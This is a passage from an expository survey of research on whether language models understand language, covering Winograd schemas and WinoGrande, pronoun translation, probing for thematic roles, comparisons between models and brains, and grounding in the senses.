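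Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern claimed only, as Turing had, that a program with a high score would be doing something that requires thought in people. They dismissed Searle's Chinese room, arguing that a system that produced such complex behaviour without understanding would probably be too large to fit in the universe. They expected programs to succeed by using stored knowledge and explicit reasoning, as Cyc does, although the rules allowed any method.

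Writing schemas proved harder than expected. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that Davis could produce about three an hour. One difficulty is that readers don't use knowledge alone to decide what a pronoun refers to. In "The demonstrators were denied a permit by the city council because they feared violence", most readers take "they" to mean the demonstrators. The facts about permits are the same as in the active version, but the demonstrators are now the subject of the sentence. A schema therefore tests knowledge only if its wording doesn't push readers towards one answer.

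### From guessing to 90%

The only Winograd schema contest took place in July 2016. Its first round used 60 pronouns from existing texts instead of schemas. In one example, from *Little Women*, Mrs. March gives a mother tea and gruel while "she" dresses the baby "as if it had been her own", so "she" must be Mrs. March. The best entry scored 58%, according to Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz's web page *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, which has the same title as the 2012 paper. People scored over 90%, according to Quartz's *easy questions that computers are terrible at answering*, which also notes that Google and Baidu did not enter. Nobody qualified for the second round, which would have used real schemas.

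Most entrants had given their programs only the facts needed for the examples already published, and these programs did no better than chance on new ones.

Language models soon did much better with a simple method. In 2018 Trinh and Le replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn, producing "because the trophy is too big" and "because the suitcase is too big", and chose whichever sentence their models rated as more probable. Others then gave models extra training on similar sentences. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, list the resulting scores on the standard set of 273 sentences:

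| Method | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Word statistics combined with stored knowledge (2016) | 52.8 |
| Searching the web for evidence (2018) | 57.1 |
| Trinh and Le's language models (2018) | 63.8 |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 70.7 |
| BERT, after training on sentences written by students (2019) | 72.2 |
| RoBERTa, after the same training (2019) | 83.1 |
| RoBERTa, after training on WinoGrande (2019) | 90.1 |
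| People, in two studies | 92.1 and 96.5 |

These models were far smaller than the universe, so either they understood something or the 2012 reply to Searle was wrong.

### WinoGrande and its filter

Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected that the models were using clues the authors of the schemas had missed. They paid online workers to write 77,000 new questions, with a blank in place of the pronoun. To vary the topics, each pair had to include a word from a randomly assigned how-to article. Other workers then tried to answer the questions, and about 53,000 passed this check. A filtering program, AFLITE, looked for remaining clues:

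1. It trains RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, uses it to convert each of the others into a list of numbers, and discards the 6,000.
2. It trains 64 simple classifiers on these lists, each on a different random sample of 10,000, and has each predict the answers to the rest.
3. It gives each question a score, which is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of predictions.
4. It removes the 500 highest-scoring questions, as long as their scores are at least 0.75, and repeats from step 2 until fewer than 500 qualify.

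In one of the removed questions, William could climb only beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones because "he" was very weak. A program can get this right by matching the negative word "weak" with the less successful climber.

The filter left 12,282 questions. People answered 94.0% of the test questions correctly, and RoBERTa answered 79.1%. RoBERTa scored 50% when given only the words around the blank, so the obvious word associations were gone. But the filter doesn't separate superficial clues from real understanding. If RoBERTa had worked out from the climbing that William was weak, the answer might have been just as easy to predict from its numbers. Removing the questions that were easy for RoBERTa also guaranteed some drop in its score.

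RoBERTa scored 74.7% after training on about 10,000 unfiltered questions, but no better than chance after training on 9,248 filtered ones. It seems to have learned the task mainly from the kind of question the filter removed.

### Clues, leaks and half-right pairs

In 2018 Trichelair and colleagues found that 37 of the 273 original sentences (13.6%) also broke the rules, because word associations gave away the answers. In one, a tree has crashed through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. "It" must be the roof, because people don't repair trees. Kocijan and colleagues give a less obvious case, in which Joe has sold his house, bought a new one, and will be moving out of "it" on Thursday. Google reported 481,000 pages containing "moving out of his old house" and two containing "moving out of his new house".

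Associations can also lead a program to the wrong answer. WinoBias, another set from 2018, uses sentences about jobs that mostly men or mostly women do. Programs of the time scored up to 21.1 points lower when the pronoun's gender went against the stereotype for the job.

As with Little John's box in the pen, some answers had probably leaked into the training data, since hundreds of articles discuss the trophy and the suitcase. Six of the student-written training sentences are very similar to sentences in the test. Kocijan and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Elazar and colleagues attributed much of the progress to leaks, leftover clues and lenient scoring. When Elazar and colleagues corrected for these, models did significantly worse.

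Scoring is lenient if it gives credit for half a pair. A program that always answers "the trophy" gets half the sentences right but no complete pairs. If a program gets a share *p* of the sentences right, its share of complete pairs is between 2*p* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and *p*. A score of 60% could therefore mean only 20% of pairs, while a score of 90% means at least 80%. Counting pairs makes the biggest difference for mediocre programs. Pairs can't be counted across all of WinoGrande, because the filter often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other, leaving about a third of the questions without a partner.

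Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped devise the test, were among those who declared it beaten. They and their co-authors concluded that it was easy for people and easy to mark, but not an adequate test of common sense. They had assumed that because people use knowledge to interpret pronouns, programs would have to as well. The schemas also covered too little. Only one involved reasoning about what one person knows about another's beliefs, and none had a pronoun for something the text never names, such as "they" in "I went to the hospital but they sent me home". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find "clever tricks" for this one kind of problem.

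Their criticism of the test is convincing, but their evidence that language models lack common sense is weaker because it comes from models available in 2022 or earlier. They suggested that better tests would be free-form questions about long documents and new tasks explained in words. Current models routinely handle both, although the answers are much harder to mark than a choice between two nouns.

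### WinoGrande in Estonian

By 2025 the best models had matched human accuracy on WinoGrande too. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5% for GPT-4, and Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues measured 94.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025). They measured only 83.5% for GPT-5, but they had turned off its reasoning.

Ojastu and colleagues translated all 1,767 test questions into Estonian by hand. They found 89 that were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct, and corrected them in the Estonian version. A perfect reader who guessed on those 89 in English would score about 97.5%, so the English test can hardly distinguish the best models. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 translate the English questions, giving it detailed instructions and examples.

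| Model | English (%) | Estonian, translated by people (%) | Estonian, translated by GPT-4.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.7 | 93.7 | 87.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.6 | 91.1 | 82.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.4 | 82.6 | 77.2 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 84.3 | 78.4 | 72.7 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 83.4 | 71.4 | 66.2 |

The first two columns make Estonian look slightly easier than it is, because only the Estonian version has the corrections. On the 89 faulty questions, four open models averaged 56.5% in English and 73.0% in the corrected Estonian.

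Every model in the table did worse on the machine translation. GPT-4.1's translation changed the meaning of 11.8% of the 1,617 questions that Ojastu and colleagues compared. In one, Jessica's dog bites Christine's cat in English, but the cat bites the dog in Estonian. An earlier machine translation, made with a short prompt, changed the meaning of 15.2%. The open models also lost 3.3 points on questions that kept their meaning, so other faults must have mattered too.

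A translation can also make a question too easy. In one question, a girl eats fewer beans than meat because the (blank) made her full. English "made" fits both nouns, but Estonian *tegi* is singular, so only "meat" is grammatical, and a level-one program could answer the question. The human translators avoided this by writing that she became full "from" the food.

### Pronouns in translation

In 2016, translation programs got French pronouns wrong even when it was obvious what they referred to. Davis gave three of them "The girls sang a song and they danced", and all three translated "they" as the masculine *ils* instead of the feminine *elles*. *Ils* is probably much more common than *elles*, so it is usually the safer guess.

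Davis also found that 33 of 144 published schemas could become translation tests if one of the two parties was a group of men and the other a group of women. *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation* (Davis, 2020) reports a January 2020 test of 37 such pairs, some of them about objects with different genders in French. Google Translate chose the right pronoun in both sentences of three pairs, and DeepL did so in four. In nearly all the others, they used the same pronoun twice. In the pair about the councilmen and a group of women demonstrators, both programs translated "they" as *elles* whether "they" feared or advocated violence. Each program chose the right pronoun in about 55% of the individual sentences, even though the changed word rarely affected the translation.

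Other languages allow similar tests. German *ihre* can mean "her" or "their". If Marie finds five abandoned kittens, *ihre Mutter* refers to the kittens' mother when the next sentence says she has died, but to Marie's mother when it says she is displeased.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis, 2025) tests whether reasoning step by step helps models translate pronouns. In one question, the first sentence mentions a river and the second says "It feels great to finally see it". The model receives a French translation of the first sentence and chooses between two translations of the second. The final "it" has to be *la* if the first sentence uses the feminine noun *rivière*, and *le* if it uses the masculine *fleuve*. This takes less knowledge than a Winograd schema, because the model only has to find the noun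 and match its gender.

The reasoning prompt told the model to find what the pronoun refers to before choosing. Ataee and colleagues developed their prompts on one set of 100 questions and kept another 100 for the final test:

| Model | Development set, no reasoning prompt (%) | Development set, reasoning prompt (%) | Final set, no reasoning prompt (%) | Final set, reasoning prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
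| GPT-4o | 82 | 88 | 92 | 97 |
| GPT-4 | 86 | 78 | 95 | 88 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 82 | 81 | 88 | 84 |
| Phi-4 | 78 | 82 | 92 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 68 | 74 | 80 | 81 |

Reasoning helped GPT-4o on both sets and hurt GPT-4 on both. Phi-4 gained on one and lost on the other. Each set has only 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be chance. DeepSeek-R1 reasons regardless of the prompt, so the difference between its two scores doesn't measure the effect of reasoning. All five models are old by the standards of late 2026.

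In a related test, the model had to repeat a word choice from the first sentence. If the French translation of that sentence used *attaque* for "attack", the second sentence had to use it too, not *assaut*. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's score on this test from 88% to 96% on the development set, and from 94% to 96% on the final set.

Ataee and colleagues also had the models write the second sentence themselves. With reasoning, GPT-4o's score for matching the wording of a reference translation rose from 49 to 54 out of 100, while the score for Llama 3.2, a much weaker model, fell from 27 to 23. They describe a "wise get wiser" effect, in which models that already translate well gain more from reasoning. GPT-4 fits this pattern when it writes translations but not when it chooses between them. The writing scores don't measure how many more pronouns the models got right, because they cover the whole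 sentence and could rise from better wording elsewhere.

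## Who did what to whom inside language models

The two versions of a Winograd schema have the same grammar, so the reader needs knowledge to interpret them. By contrast, only grammar shows who saved whom in "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author saved the lawyer", because the sentences contain the same words and either person could plausibly save the other. A level-one program gets the answer from its parse. Language models contain enough grammatical information for researchers to build very accurate parsers from them, but that doesn't show whether a model trained only to predict words works out who did what to whom, or uses the answer.

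### Judging by shared words

Early evidence was discouraging. In 2019 Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen studied entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence must be true if another is. They took BERT, a 2018 language model that learns by filling in missing words, and trained it further on hundreds of thousands of example pairs. It was right on about 84% of ordinary test pairs. But when given pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", it usually answered that the second sentence followed from the first. It was right on fewer than one in five of these trick pairs, in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it.

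BERT had learned the shortcut from the sentence pairs in its further training. In those pairs, a sentence made up of words from the other nearly always followed from it. Adding trick pairs to the training removed most of the errors. In 2020 McCoy, Junghyun Min and Linzen compared 100 copies of BERT that differed only in random details of the further training. All scored within about a point of one another on the ordinary test, but their scores on sentences with the subject and object swapped ranged from 0% to 66%. A good score on ordinary text is therefore poor evidence that a model uses roles. Because the shortcut came from the further training, these results don't show what BERT had learned from predicting words.

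### The lawyer and the author

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, tested models trained only to predict words: BERT, GPT-2 (2019), and Llama 2 and Persimmon (both 2023). They examined the models' internal states instead of asking them questions, partly because a wrong answer might only mean the model had misunderstood the question.

The researchers wrote 94 base sentences with four variants each. The table shows the variants of "The lawyer saved the author" and how similar each kind of variant was to its base sentence, both in the models and in people's judgement.

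| Variant | What changed | Closeness in all four models | Closeness for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author saved the lawyer | Roles | 1st | Joint 3rd |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | Grammar | 2nd | Joint 1st |
| The attorney rescued the writer | Words | 3rd | Joint 1st |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | Words, grammar and roles | 4th | Joint 3rd |

A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, which it revises in every layer. Each list has 768 numbers in BERT and GPT-2, and 4,096 in the two larger models. Denning and colleagues took the list for the full stop as a summary of the whole sentence, or in BERT the list for a special marker that serves this purpose. They compared two lists *a* and *b* by their cosine similarity:

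cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + ... + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Here |*a*| is the length of *a* treated as an arrow. The result is 1 if the two arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Denning and colleagues first rescaled the numbers so that a few very large ones would not determine the result.

For comparison, 117 people rated the similarity of pairs of sentences from 1 (completely different) to 100 (identical). Each person saw only one pair of each kind, mixed with unrelated pairs that hid the purpose of the study.

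In every model, the sentence with swapped roles was closer to the original than the passive was, although the passive describes the same event. People judged the passive to be closer. For them, swapping the roles alone made a sentence as different from the original as changing the roles, the grammar and the words together.

Denning and colleagues conclude that syntax influenced the models' representations more than roles did, but shared words could also explain the result. "The author saved the lawyer" has exactly the same words as the original, while the passive adds "was" and "by". A program that ignored grammar and averaged the numbers for each word would give the swapped sentence a perfect similarity of 1. Word choice clearly affected the representations, because replacing words with near-synonyms moved a sentence further from the original than reversing who saved whom. The experiment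 shows that roles had little effect on the overall representation, but it doesn't cleanly separate the effect of grammar from the effect of shared words.

### Roles in the attention heads

A few of a model's numbers might still encode roles, even if the rest obscure them. To check, Denning and colleagues wrote 1,200 sentences about giving. They used 12 constructions, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man", and included versions with the giver and receiver swapped. They trained a simple classifier on ten of the constructions to tell whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver, then tested it on the other two, where guessing would score 50%.

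Using the models' lists of numbers, the classifier mostly scored below 60%. Its best average, about 63%, came from a layer of GPT-2, but scores for that layer ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which two constructions were left out. The classifier evidently had not found a sign that identified the giver across constructions.

Attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between words, gave much better results. For each word, a head sets a weight on each of the others, and these weights determine how much of their information goes into the word's new list of numbers. BERT has 144 heads, and the classifier scored 79% using the best one. In most constructions, that head put more weight from the verb on the agent than on the patient, regardless of which was the grammatical subject. BERT had learned the difference between an agent and a grammatical subject from word prediction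 alone.

By comparison, 70.3% of people rated sentences with the same roles as more similar. This doesn't mean that BERT's head is better than people at finding roles, because the classifier had learned from 9,000 labelled pairs. The participants were giving an impression of similarity, without being told to look for roles.

Denning and colleagues could run this test only on BERT, because in the other three models information passes only from earlier words to later ones. They also did not test whether switching the heads off made BERT's predictions worse, so the information about roles may have little effect on what BERT does.

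All four models are old and small by current standards. Denning and colleagues also deliberately chose models without the training on human feedback that companies normally add before releasing a chatbot. The study measured internal states, so it can't show how often even these models would answer "Who saved the author?" correctly.

### Comparing models with the brain

Other researchers have compared models' internal states with brain activity. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a 2021 study found language models could predict nearly all the predictable brain activity in people taking in sentences. A 2024 reanalysis attributed much of this result to how the researchers had split their data and to the tendency of consecutive brain measurements to resemble each other. Much of the rest may come from vocabulary, as the title of *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not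 Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* suggests. Sentences in a natural story mostly use different words, so a model can tell them apart without any information about roles.

Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki removed this advantage in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* (2026). They wrote six sets of 18 sentences, with mostly the same words within each set. One set includes "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". Thirty people read all 108 sentences in a brain scanner, four times each. For every pair of sentences, the researchers calculated how similar the two patterns of brain activity were, and how similar the sentences were according to several computer models. Then they checked whether the two sets of similarities rose and fell together.

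Across all 5,778 pairs, every main method compared matched the brain to some extent. The table shows the correlations for the 918 pairs from within the same set, and how well each method matched about 500 other people's ratings of how similar the sentences were in meaning.

| How the computer compares two sentences | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
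| Averages the words and ignores their order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Uses the internal states of language models (average of five) | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Draws each sentence as a graph of linked concepts | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Compares agent with agent, patient with patient, and so on | 0.070 | 0.683 |

The negative numbers come mainly from sentences with swapped roles. A method that compares words but ignores their order rates these sentences as very similar, while the brain responds to them quite differently. The language models fell between this method and the two that represent structure explicitly.

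In an assessment published with the earlier version, *When word order matters* (2025), eLife's editors called the evidence "solid" but noted that the sentences were highly controlled and that some analyses could have been more thorough. People's own ratings of meaning also had almost exactly zero correlation with brain activity on these pairs. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the tasks were too different, since the raters compared sentences side by side and the people in the scanner read them one at a time. They may be right, but a model's score of −0.045 is weak evidence that it has missed the meaning when people's own ratings score about zero.

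The most successful method in the table also depends on a language model. GPT-4 labelled the agent, the patient and six other parts of each sentence, and the program then compared the words in matching parts. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the similarity of the pairs directly, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, higher than any method in the table. They accept that language models encode roles and can use them, but claim that the models don't combine this information into a representation of the sentence like the brain's. The five models had all received some training beyond word prediction, so the study doesn't show what models learn from word prediction alone.

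Elliot Murphy (2026), in *No country for old linguists*, warns that a match between a model and the brain can narrow the possible mechanisms but can't identify one. A mismatch needs similar caution, because two systems could both work out who brought what to whom but store the answer in different forms.

### Does grammar come before meaning?

If models work out grammar in their early layers and meaning in later ones, that would resemble Ostapov's ladder. Ian Tenney, Dipanjan Das and Ellie Pavlick reported this order in 2019 for a 24-layer version of BERT. They trained a classifier to recover a property, such as a word's part of speech, first from the bottom of the model and then with one more layer added at a time. If Δ*ₗ* is the improvement from adding layer *l*, the typical layer for that property is

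(1·Δ₁ + 2·Δ₂ + ... + 24·Δ₂₄) / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + ... + Δ₂₄)

This average was about layer 3 for parts of speech, 6 for grammatical links between words, between 6 and 7 for thematic roles, and 9 for what pronouns refer to. The order matches the textbook one, but less than one layer separates grammatical links from thematic roles, and the order holds only on average. In some sentences, BERT seemed to determine part of the meaning first and then change its analysis of a word's grammar.

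Jingcheng Niu, Wenjie Lu and Gerald Penn re-examined this work in 2022 and found no conclusive support for a division into layers of grammar and layers of meaning. When they also accounted for a word's position in the sentence and for random variation in training the classifier, they found stronger patterns than the one across layers.

The imaging study shows how much such results can depend on the analysis. Fodor and colleagues also tested each layer of Llama 3, a 2024 model. At first, the best match with the brain over all the sentence pairs was around layer 2, which would put sentence structure near the beginning of the model. But the early layers also reflected superficial features such as sentence length. After the researchers controlled for how similar the sentences looked on the screen, the best match was around layer 28.

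Fang (2025), in *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)*, reports that six models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, process syntax in analogous layers, while the brain uses distinct regions for different levels of syntax. This finding does not establish whether the models process meaning after syntax.

Even a clear order would not prove that the later step depends on the earlier one. To test that, researchers must remove the grammatical information and see what the model can no longer do. Yanai Elazar and colleagues tried this kind of removal in 2021 and found that how easily a classifier can recover a property is a poor guide to how much the model's predictions depend on it. The evidence from layers is therefore too weak to show that language models work from grammar to meaning.

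### Asking the models

In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) asked people and 31 language models questions about difficult sentences. These are the scores for four kinds of sentence. GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model from 2025, ran at low reasoning effort.

| Sentence and question | Right answer | People (%) | o3 (%) | GPT-5 (%) |
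|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. Who did the student like? | The teacher | 32.3 | 98 | 98 |
| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. Did the barber climb the mountain? | No | 36.9 | 100 | 100 |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. Did the chef hire someone? | No | 41.7 | 95 | 65 |
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. Did the man hunt the deer? | No | 13.3 | 49 | 32 |

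The models did very well on the nested sentences, which have few clues besides grammar to who did what to whom. People did badly partly because they saw each word for less than half a second, couldn't look back, and had five seconds to answer, while the models received the whole sentence at once. So the human scores don't show that people are worse at grammar than GPT-5.

The last two sentences can lead readers to a wrong parse, such as taking "the deer" as the object of "hunted". More reasoning raised GPT-5's score on the deer sentences by 55 points and on the chef sentences by 29. The deer question tests more than parsing, though. The sentence doesn't specify what the man was hunting, so a reader who parses it correctly might still guess the deer.

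A model can also get the right answer by relying on plausibility. For "The cat that the dog chased meowed", it could answer "Who chased the cat?" from what it has learned about dogs. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) therefore paired ordinary sentences with odd ones, such as "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted". A model that matches animals to their usual sounds will get this backwards. The sentences had one to six nested clauses. The table shows how Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, did on the easiest questions, which asked what someone did or who did something to whom.

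| Nested clauses | Ordinary, no reasoning (%) | Odd, no reasoning (%) | Ordinary, with reasoning (%) | Odd, with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 | 95.4 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| 2 | 88.4 | 81.8 | 99.5 | 93.4 |
| 3 | 84.1 | 66.9 | 97.9 | 93.4 |
| 6 | 80.9 | 43.0 | 94.6 | 91.9 |

Without reasoning, Claude relied more on plausibility as the sentences grew deeper, but reasoning nearly eliminated the difference on these questions. Other models handled the odd sentences less well. When asked who read a mailman his rights, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that nobody in the sentence did, although the grammar made clear that the teacher did. DeepSeek-R1 answered the same question correctly after 3,498 tokens (words or parts of words) of circular reasoning, compared with 601 tokens for Claude.

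People write nothing close to six nested clauses, so the bottom row matters little for ordinary use. Sentences with one nested clause are common in real text, and Claude was nearly always right about them, even when they described horses trumpeting.

English word order also makes these questions easier, because the first noun is usually the agent. *ROLECUE* (2026) tests whether models rely on this pattern in English, German, Turkish, Japanese, Korean and Bangla. Each sentence has one version with the agent first and one with the patient first, and the model has to say who is acting on whom. In German, Turkish and Japanese it has to use case endings or particles, and a model that always picks the first noun will fail every sentence that begins with the patient.

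### Do tests made for people work on models?

Many of these tests come from research on people. In *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models*, Callegari and Simonsen (2026) object to using them in the same way on language models. Linguists distinguish competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it. Traditional tests use people's performance as evidence of their competence. Callegari and Simonsen argue that models don't learn language as people do and have no competence in the human sense, so the same answers from a model aren't evidence of such competence. They compare models and people to aeroplanes and birds, which fly by different means. They accept tests that only measure how well a model performs.

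This objection has some force against Denning and colleagues, who describe internal representations as "something closer to the underlying 'competence'". Their study compares a model's internal states with people's ratings, but the imaging study suggests that even in people, ratings may not match internal states. If someone had judged the participants by their brain activity and BERT by its answers, the contrast might have looked different.

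But the objection doesn't rule out learning how a model gets its answers. Researchers can change one feature of a sentence and see whether the answer changes, without assuming that the model works like a person. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 38 points lower on the most deeply nested odd sentences than on ordinary ones with the same structure. This is a result about performance, but it also shows that many of Claude's right answers depended on plausibility, whether or not Claude handles grammar as people do.

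## Learning about the perceptible world from text, and from text with images

A language model can work out which animal trumpeted in "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted", but a model trained only on text has never received the sound and can connect "trumpet" only with other words. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He asked how the symbols in a system could mean something to the system itself, not just to the people who read them.

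Harnad's example was a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition the person looks up leads only to more characters. Someone who already speaks a language might eventually decipher the Chinese, as scholars have done with ancient scripts, by drawing on that language and on what people generally write about. Someone with no first language would keep going from one definition to another. Similarly, when Quillian's program followed "plant" to "food", the definition of "food" led only to more definitions.

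Harnad's solution was to tie some words directly to the senses and build the rest from those. A child who has learned from experience what horses and stripes look like can learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then recognize one at first sight. Fairly few words may need to be tied directly to the senses. Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, cite an estimate of at least 1% of the vocabulary, or about 400 words.

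### The octopus argument

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models. They defined meaning as the relation between a piece of language and something outside language, usually what the speaker wants to communicate. Their argument is a story about an octopus:

1. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable.
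2. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but is extremely good at finding statistical patterns.
3. O learns which words occur in similar contexts, and in time can predict B's replies very accurately.
4. O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. This works for small talk.
5. A invents a coconut catapult and sends B instructions for building one. O couldn't build it, but can reply "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say such things. A may be satisfied, since A assumes that the words mean what B would have meant by them.
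6. An angry bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to use them in defence. O doesn't know what "bear" or "stick" refers to and has nothing useful to say.

Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language can't, even in principle, learn meaning.

Bender and Koller used the plea for help with a bear to show that the octopus, O, lacked understanding. When they typed a similar plea into GPT-2 in 2020, the replies were useless, but current models give sensible advice. O had overheard only two people, who had never discussed bears, whereas a language model trains on many accounts of bear attacks. Bender and Koller's conclusion doesn't depend on the bear, though, because they could say that good advice is just a more elaborate "Cool idea, great job!" In that case no reply in words could count against them, and the argument would rest on their definition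 of meaning.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill rejected that definition in 2022. They argued that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, and that what a word refers to is only one part of its meaning. People understand words for things that don't exist and for things nobody can point at, such as justice. On this view, O has learned a good deal about coconuts, for example that they grow on trees and people eat them.

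Both sides can agree that O couldn't pick out a coconut from a pile of objects, but they disagree about how much that matters. It would matter less if the relations between words closely matched the relations between things, because O could then work out most of the connections from a few examples, much as Harnad's child recognizes the zebra. There is some evidence of such a match. *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026) describes 2023 work in which a linear mapping (roughly, multiplication by a single table of numbers) converted the internal representations of text-only models into those of models trained on images with text, so the two kinds of model had arranged their concepts in partly the same way.

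### Rating a flower without smelling one

*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* imagines an expedition to a planet whose inhabitants have gone, leaving only a huge archive of text, and asks how much of their perceptual world a visitor could recover from the archive. Researchers can study the same question with language models because psychologists have asked thousands of people how they experience the things that words stand for.

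In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) used two of these surveys. In the Glasgow survey, 829 people rated words on questions such as how pleasant or exciting each one is. In the Lancaster survey, 3,500 people rated how much they experience each word's meaning through each sense, and through actions with each part of the body. Xu and colleagues put the same questions, with slightly different wording, to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini, about 4,442 words that appear in both surveys. A model asked how much it experienced something by smelling would reply that it had no body, so they asked how much human beings experience it that way.

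They then checked whether a model agreed with an individual person as closely as two people agree with each other. The table shows the number of questions on which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

| What the questions were about | Questions | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, size, gender, concreteness, ease of imagining | 7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Touch, hearing, smell, taste, sight, sensations inside the body | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
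| Actions with the legs, arms, mouth, torso or head | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lower rows may even make the models look better than they are. Xu and colleagues could compare 22,730 pairs of people on each question in the first row, but only 105 pairs on each sense and 196 on each kind of action. With fewer pairs, it is harder to show that a model does worse.

Every row, including the first, covers both concrete words like "flower" and abstract words like "justice". The pattern hardly changed when Xu and colleagues accounted for how concrete each word was.

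Ratings on one question at a time can miss how concepts relate to one another. Pasta and roses might both score high for smell, but pasta is more like noodles than roses when taste and appearance are also considered. Xu and colleagues therefore combined the ratings within each group of questions and compared the distances between words. The OpenAI models again matched people best on the first group, only slightly less well on the senses, and far less well on actions. The decline from the senses to actions appears only in the OpenAI models, because the Google models did about equally badly on both.

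Xu and colleagues suggest that the trouble with actions may arise because people describe movements less often in writing, or because concepts of movement depend more on having a body. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

GPT-4 and Gemini had trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained only on text. If images helped, they should have helped most on questions related to sight. Ease of imagining is closely related to sight (people's ratings of the two correlate at 0.69), while taste is not (0.01). GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 was larger on the sight-related questions. How strongly a question related to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's lead and 26% in Gemini's lead over PaLM.

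Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, welcome this comparison as a way to separate what language and the senses each contribute to concepts. The comparison can't isolate the effect of images, because the newer model in each pair differed from the older one in many other ways, and the companies have not published the details. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, which trained only on text, performed about as well as GPT-4, so images may not have been necessary for GPT-4's score.

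### Newer models

Later studies have found that the gap on the senses has mostly closed in the best models, but they offer little evidence that training on images closed it.

Conde and colleagues gave parts of the same surveys to eight models, mostly small ones. The models again agreed with people less on the senses, and those trained with images did no better on sight than the others. Some errors were strange. People rated "lemon" 4.45 out of 5 for taste and GPT-4o rated it 4.49, but the small model Gemma 2 9B rated it 0.01. Gemma's training text must have included many mentions of sour lemons, so it may have failed at the rating task rather than lacked information about lemons.

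Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models on another survey, in which people had rated how strongly they related 751 nouns to colour, taste, emotion and other things. These are the correlations with people's ratings for eight of the models:

| Model | Trained with images | Five senses questions | One movement question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 0.88 | 0.12 |
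| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 3 8B | No | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 3-VL 8B | Yes | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −0.16 | 0.53 |

The answers of two separate groups of people would correlate at about 0.87 on average across the survey's 14 questions, so the leading models are close to the human level on the senses. Llama improved greatly with size, without images. Qwen 3 8B did far better than Qwen 3-VL 8B, the version of about the same size that takes in pictures. The two also differ in other parts of their training, so the images may not have caused the drop, but a model doesn't need images to do well here.

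*Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) studies models that receive pictures while judging how concrete or imaginable a word is, and its title suggests that the pictures can make those judgments worse. It also cites a 2025 study in which text-only representations captured more information about experience than image-trained ones and matched brain activity better.

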